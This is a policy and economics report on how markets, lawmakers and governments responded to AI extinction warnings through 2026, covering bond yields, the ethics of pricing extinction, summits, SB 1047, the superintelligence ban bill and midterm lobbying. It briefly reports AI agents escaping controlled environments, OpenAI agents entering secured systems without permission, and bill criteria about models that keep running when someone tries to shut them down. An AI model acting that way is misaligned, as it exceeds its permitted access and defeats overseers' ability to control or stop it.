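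Interest rates move in a puzzling way when AI companies release new models. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). The interest rates that investors earn on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

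Chow and colleagues' theory would predict the opposite. In a simple version of it, each release lowered investors' estimated probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points a year, but "extreme" covers both extinction and unlimited abundance. Other possible explanations are that AI's gains may go to wealthy households that save more, or that AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, finds that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data cannot settle which explanation is right. Investors seem to react to news about AI, but nobody can yet tell from bond yields whether they fear extinction.

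### Objections to pricing extinction

All these calculations base the value of life on how people respond to very small risks, such as those of a slightly more dangerous job. Scaling up from there works well for a 1% risk. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so by simple multiplication people would want 6% more consumption in return. The earlier utility function with risk aversion of 2 gives 6.5%. For a 10% risk, multiplication gives 60% more, but with that utility function consumption would have to triple. Evidence from ordinary jobs cannot show which is right, because nobody has observed whole populations making such a choice. Jones prefers risk aversion above 1, as many economists do. He finds it unappealing that with logarithmic utility any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited wealth.

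Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is far worse because it would also destroy humanity's potential, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

Counting future generations makes safety more valuable, but it can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk in the first paper. If AI does not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, at a risk aversion of 2. If lives become twice as long, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The lower death rate then makes the future about eleven times as valuable, partly because the population grows faster. In Jones's simpler example, without this faster growth, the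 acceptable risk is still as high as 50%. Anyone who cares mainly about humanity having a future will see these high limits as a reason to reject the model. People who want to spend more on safety do not need to decide how to count future generations, because the 0.085-point test counts only people alive today.

The models also assume that the people who bear the risk share in the gains, which most Americans doubt. Even if everyone did gain, people would disagree about the gamble. With the same utility function, a person who consumes half the American average would accept up to a 29% risk for unlimited wealth, while a person who consumes twice the average would accept at most 7%. Jones suggested in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, in which case the people building AI could sincerely accept a gamble that most others would refuse.

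Most people also have not agreed to the gamble. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has chosen the risk, but an AI company in California can put people in Kenya at risk without asking them. Governments already impose some risks without each person's consent, for example when they set speed limits, but those risks are small and voters can remove the officials responsible. Jones expects companies left to themselves to take too much risk, because most of the harm would fall on others. He raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A tax would make companies bear some of the cost of the danger, but it would not give people in other countries a say.

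## What lawmakers and governments did

Governments have responded to the extinction warnings mostly with summits, voluntary agreements and proposals. By early December 2026, the US Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Legislators talked about human survival more than ever that autumn, but the measures that got furthest in Washington dealt with electricity costs and chip exports.

### From Bletchley to Paris

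A week before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Rishi Sunak quoted the Statement on AI Risk in a speech and then told people not to lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction and imposed no obligations. The summit's most lasting result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models.

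In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. A bipartisan group of senators recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little followed, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

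California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and let the state sue them over "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

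By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments were talking mainly about investment. The organisers had replaced "Safety" in the event's name with "Action", and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. J. D. Vance told delegates not to wring their hands about safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the declaration did not address national security enough, and within days it had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

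### Calls for rules in September 2026

Some members of Congress were worried about AI before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Colleagues could accept their argument without believing in superintelligence because it relied on incidents that had already happened.

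Better-known politicians then responded to the warnings by Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up", and on a television talk show Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, highlighted legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the House speaker, Mike Johnson, for a special session on AI. But the House was about to adjourn until after the November elections, and Johnson preferred that Trump call AI leaders to a meeting, saying legislatures tend to cover things with "red tape".

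Senate leaders were more willing to act. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, discussed a "path forward" on legislation with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on the night that Dario Amodei published his September essay. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to propose that developers be able to switch off their systems, but he needed every senator's consent. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on another AI company. When he explained what he wanted from Congress, he began with workers, children and people living near data centres, then added that the models should not "blow up the internet and/or the world."

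On 15 September, Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon were both due to speak at a conference in Washington. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identifies it as the Pro-Human Assembly. The two men disagree about almost everything else, so their place on the same programme suggests that a campaign against the AI companies could draw on both the left and the populist right. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI the same day, and Sanders arranged for experts to brief senators the day after. Geoffrey Hinton later warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams.

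Some on the left thought Democrats were overreacting. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They also suspected that AI companies wanted a slowdown because of how fast those companies were spending money.

Trump said on 10 September that the warnings did not concern him, and four days later he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". At the United Nations on 22 September, he promised to "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have meant AI in general, because in the same speech he said American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. The change makes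 official statements harder to interpret, since "super intelligence" may refer to anything from a chatbot to the systems Hubinger fears.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Coxon's warning may have brought the bill more attention, but it can't have prompted the bill. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

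The bill's sponsors cited extinction more directly than the supporters of any other major proposal when they introduced it on 23 September. Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to release advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compared the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries against superintelligence.

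The scope of the permanent ban depends on which systems count as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching human performance is a much lower standard than the one in most extinction warnings. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including an ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission or keep running when someone tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents have already entered secured systems. The ban would cover models that companies already have if one such ability were enough, but a developer could avoid it by removing one ability if all were required.

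The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several AI company employees endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe".

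Sanders made his case at length in a Senate speech on 2 December, which NDTV Profit reproduced. He began with jobs, privacy, children and democracy, then said the future of the human race was an even greater concern. He quoted eleven warnings by scientists, executives and groups of staff. Four explicitly mention extinction or the death of everyone. Most of the other seven are about losing control, which people might survive. Among those seven, Paul Christiano's comes closest to a warning of extinction, because he told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

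Two of Sanders's other claims go beyond the evidence. He said that Anthropic had delayed its next model because it feared the model would escape human control, but Amodei had said that no specific concern prompted the delay. Sanders also called the local votes against data centres an "unmistakable message" to Congress, but residents had talked mostly about electricity, water and noise.

Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when the new Congress begins, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. He said that the critics might be right but that he would "rather be safe than sorry."

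### The White House accord and the talks with China

A week after his United Nations speech, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An executive order in June had already created a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government before release.

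Trump could sign the accord without changing his mind about extinction, because controls and auditors also help to prevent hacking and fraud. The accord's weakness showed within two weeks. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Amodei attended the gathering on 29 September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. One official said the company had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. AI companies complained that the rules for reporting incidents were unclear, and a law could have set a deadline for doing so.

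The United States and China also agreed to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the talks an AI dialogue. Given Trump's new vocabulary, the American name isn't evidence that the two governments agreed to discuss superintelligence. An incident channel would be useful even to a government that thinks extinction is impossible, because a rogue agent in one country can attack computers in the other.

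### Britain, the European Union and China

In late November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, and that the prospect of AI developing without human involvement had come much closer, according to Sanders's speech. Burnham's government had not promised a law to address these risks. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September listed no bill on the most capable models. A week after the update, a parliamentary committee on human rights asked for a comprehensive AI law.

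The European Union's AI Act requires companies that train the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code of practice that explains this duty lists loss of control as one of them. In July 2026, the EU postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. That delay therefore gives people worried about present harms more reason to complain than people worried about extinction.

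China signed the Bletchley declaration, and a Chinese standards committee listed AI seizing control from humans among possible future risks in a 2024 framework. The framework is some evidence that Chinese officials have considered loss of control, but one sentence reveals little about what they would give up to prevent it. China's newest AI rules, which took effect in July 2026, deal with the more immediate issue of services that imitate human companionship, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*.

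### Executives who promise wealth and warn of doom

By October, American politicians from both parties were complaining about the people who had warned about AI. They told Curi that AI executives switch between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. John Curtis, a Republican senator, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI's value to the public. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objected to Sam Altman's suggestion that the world should accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the benefits, and said nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe.

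An executive can predict both great wealth and great danger without contradiction, so the complaint is about politics. Legislators have to defend data centres to voters, which is harder when the people building them talk about catastrophe. But if executives stopped mentioning the danger, as some in Washington would like, legislators would lose information they need to regulate AI.

Anthropic's behaviour in Congress gave critics better grounds for complaint. The company had broadly opposed letting federal law override state AI laws, but in the autumn it promoted a bill that would have done so. The bill also defined a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths. After a backlash, Anthropic's head of public affairs withdrew support for parts of the bill. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made a similar complaint about OpenAI, calling its proposals vague and saying it really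 wanted to stop states from regulating. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating both companies.

At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei considered a delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are usually 6 to 12 months behind.

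Amodei also said he wanted Congress to make companies assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, and to have government agencies or licensed testers check the results. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or release of models that reached certain abilities without matching improvements in safety, the Associated Press reported. This is much stronger than the White House accord. He still rejects a general pause, the main difference between his proposal and Sanders's.

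### After the midterm elections

Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in January, and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members include Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

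Legislators from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. It will help write bills and tell Congress what went wrong when an AI system fails. Legislators with very different views about extinction can join because the caucus focuses on incidents and innovation.

These are the main federal measures, with the concern each one chiefly addresses:

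| Measure | Main concern | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Extinction and loss of control | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk and incidents | One of its two authors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic incidents | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Proposed by one senator from each party |
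| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Jobs | Introduced |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Building permits and electricity costs | Senate voted 73–25 to advance it |
| Chip export limits in the defence bill | Rivalry with China | Both parties' House leaders support adding limits |
| Executive Order 14365 | Growth and American leadership | In force since December 2025 |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal on AI catastrophe. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June. A safety group criticised it for doing too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and would require them to report incidents, assess risks and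 hire independent auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

Trahan and Obernolte, the bill's two authors, have disagreed over state laws since the election. Their bill would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She also wants disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, so the bill may become stronger but lose its Republican author.

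The debate over federal preemption of state AI laws matters for extinction risk because states have been quicker to legislate than Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told a panel on 1 December that states should keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, while Congress deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That division makes sense if Congress acts, but otherwise state laws such as California's will remain the main American rules on AI catastrophe.

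Supporters of other measures sometimes cite catastrophe too. In March, Sanders drafted a bill to halt the construction of data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The first reason it lists is that experts have warned of "catastrophic consequences". The bill could attract votes from people who care only about their electricity costs, but they might lose interest once a company agreed to pay for its own power.

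### Official numbers for catastrophe

Some laws set numerical thresholds for catastrophe, but only to define when duties apply. California's SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A lower threshold makes such a law stricter because it covers more incidents, but the backlash against Anthropic's threshold of 50 deaths suggests that many people read it as the number of deaths the company would tolerate. At $10 million per statistical life, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, half of California's threshold for damage. The thresholds don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, or distinguish a disaster that kills 51 people from one that kills everyone.

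The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate is not independent and depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

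A regulator who wanted to include extinction could set a rough limit. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the $600 billion would be cancelled out if overriding state laws raised the probability of extinction by

$600 billion / $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.018 percentage points,

or about 1 in 5,700. Tax revenue is not the same as a gain in welfare, and nobody knows whether state laws reduce the risk by even that much. But the calculation shows that officials can't treat the risk as negligible merely because it is below 1%.

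### Why Congress had not acted

In December 2025, companies including OpenAI and Meta sent lobbyists to a meeting of Democratic governors, just before Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order set up a task force to sue states over AI laws and threatened to withhold federal funds. Democratic governors said little in public about it, while several Republican governors objected to overriding state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Does Swarm of Lobbyists at Governors Summit Help Explain Democrats' Silence*. Given the timing, lobbying is an obvious explanation for the Democrats' silence, but they may have had other reasons.

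Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent money on the midterms. Public First, funded by Amodei and other supporters of regulation, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and counts Marc Andreessen among its backers, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's win rate was higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

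Campaign spending did not reliably win elections. Public First spent $15 million to help Bores win a Democratic primary in New York, but he lost to an opponent whose side got $8 million from Leading the Future. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in a strongly Republican state. Candidates also did not always agree with the groups that funded their campaigns. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, supported state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. Before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI campaign groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

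The industry has also lost important fights in legislatures. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade group had asked him to veto it. Still, lobbyists can block a bill more easily than they can get one enacted, because a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and they need to stop it at only one of those steps. In Colorado, the governor replaced a 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

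Voters' priorities explain which bills moved. Few voters choose AI as a top issue, but many were angry about data centres, and six days after the election the Senate advanced the bill that includes protection from data centres' electricity costs. Even Casar, a sponsor of the superintelligence ban, listed jobs before lives when he asked the new House majority after the vote to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives" from AI billionaires, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

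Trump's disbelief matters because any law needs his signature or enough votes to override his veto. It is harder to know what members of Congress believe. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff criticised technology leaders for building bunkers while warning of "human extinction", but that shows only that he thought the contrast would appeal to voters. Some members may be frightened but stay silent, while others may talk about extinction mainly because they dislike the companies. An anonymous survey asking legislators how likely they think extinction is, and over what period, would be much better evidence than their speeches.

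Fear of losing the lead to China also influences Republicans who accept that AI is dangerous. Thune wanted protection from the most serious threats as long as it did not harm America's ability "to stay ahead in the AI race". But the administration has not always put the race first. By May, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Commercial interests probably explain these approvals better than fear of China does.

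Congress might have failed to act even if most members believed the warnings. Asked about AI, the Republican senator Rick Scott wondered whether Congress had even passed a budget. A bipartisan bill to protect children online has stalled repeatedly, although the victims are identifiable and the issue is popular. Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, when the damage was already visible. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said Congress never does anything until it has a "holy heck moment". Waiting for such a moment would be too late to prevent extinction, so legislators who want to prevent it have to rely on smaller incidents to persuade their colleagues.

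The new Congress will remove some of these obstacles but not all. Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead the new caucus, said in September that several AI bills already had enough support and blamed Congress's leaders for the delay. Those leaders will now be Democrats, but they are already arguing over who should be in charge of AI. Some incoming committee heads are resisting a special House panel because it would reduce their authority.

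Most bills will also need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, if every seat were filled and everyone voted, 31 Republicans in the House. If Congress passes a law on dangerous models and Trump vetoes it, the main obstacles will be his disbelief in the warnings and his wish to win the AI race. Lobbying and rivalry among legislators would more likely explain a bill's failure to leave a Democratic committee.
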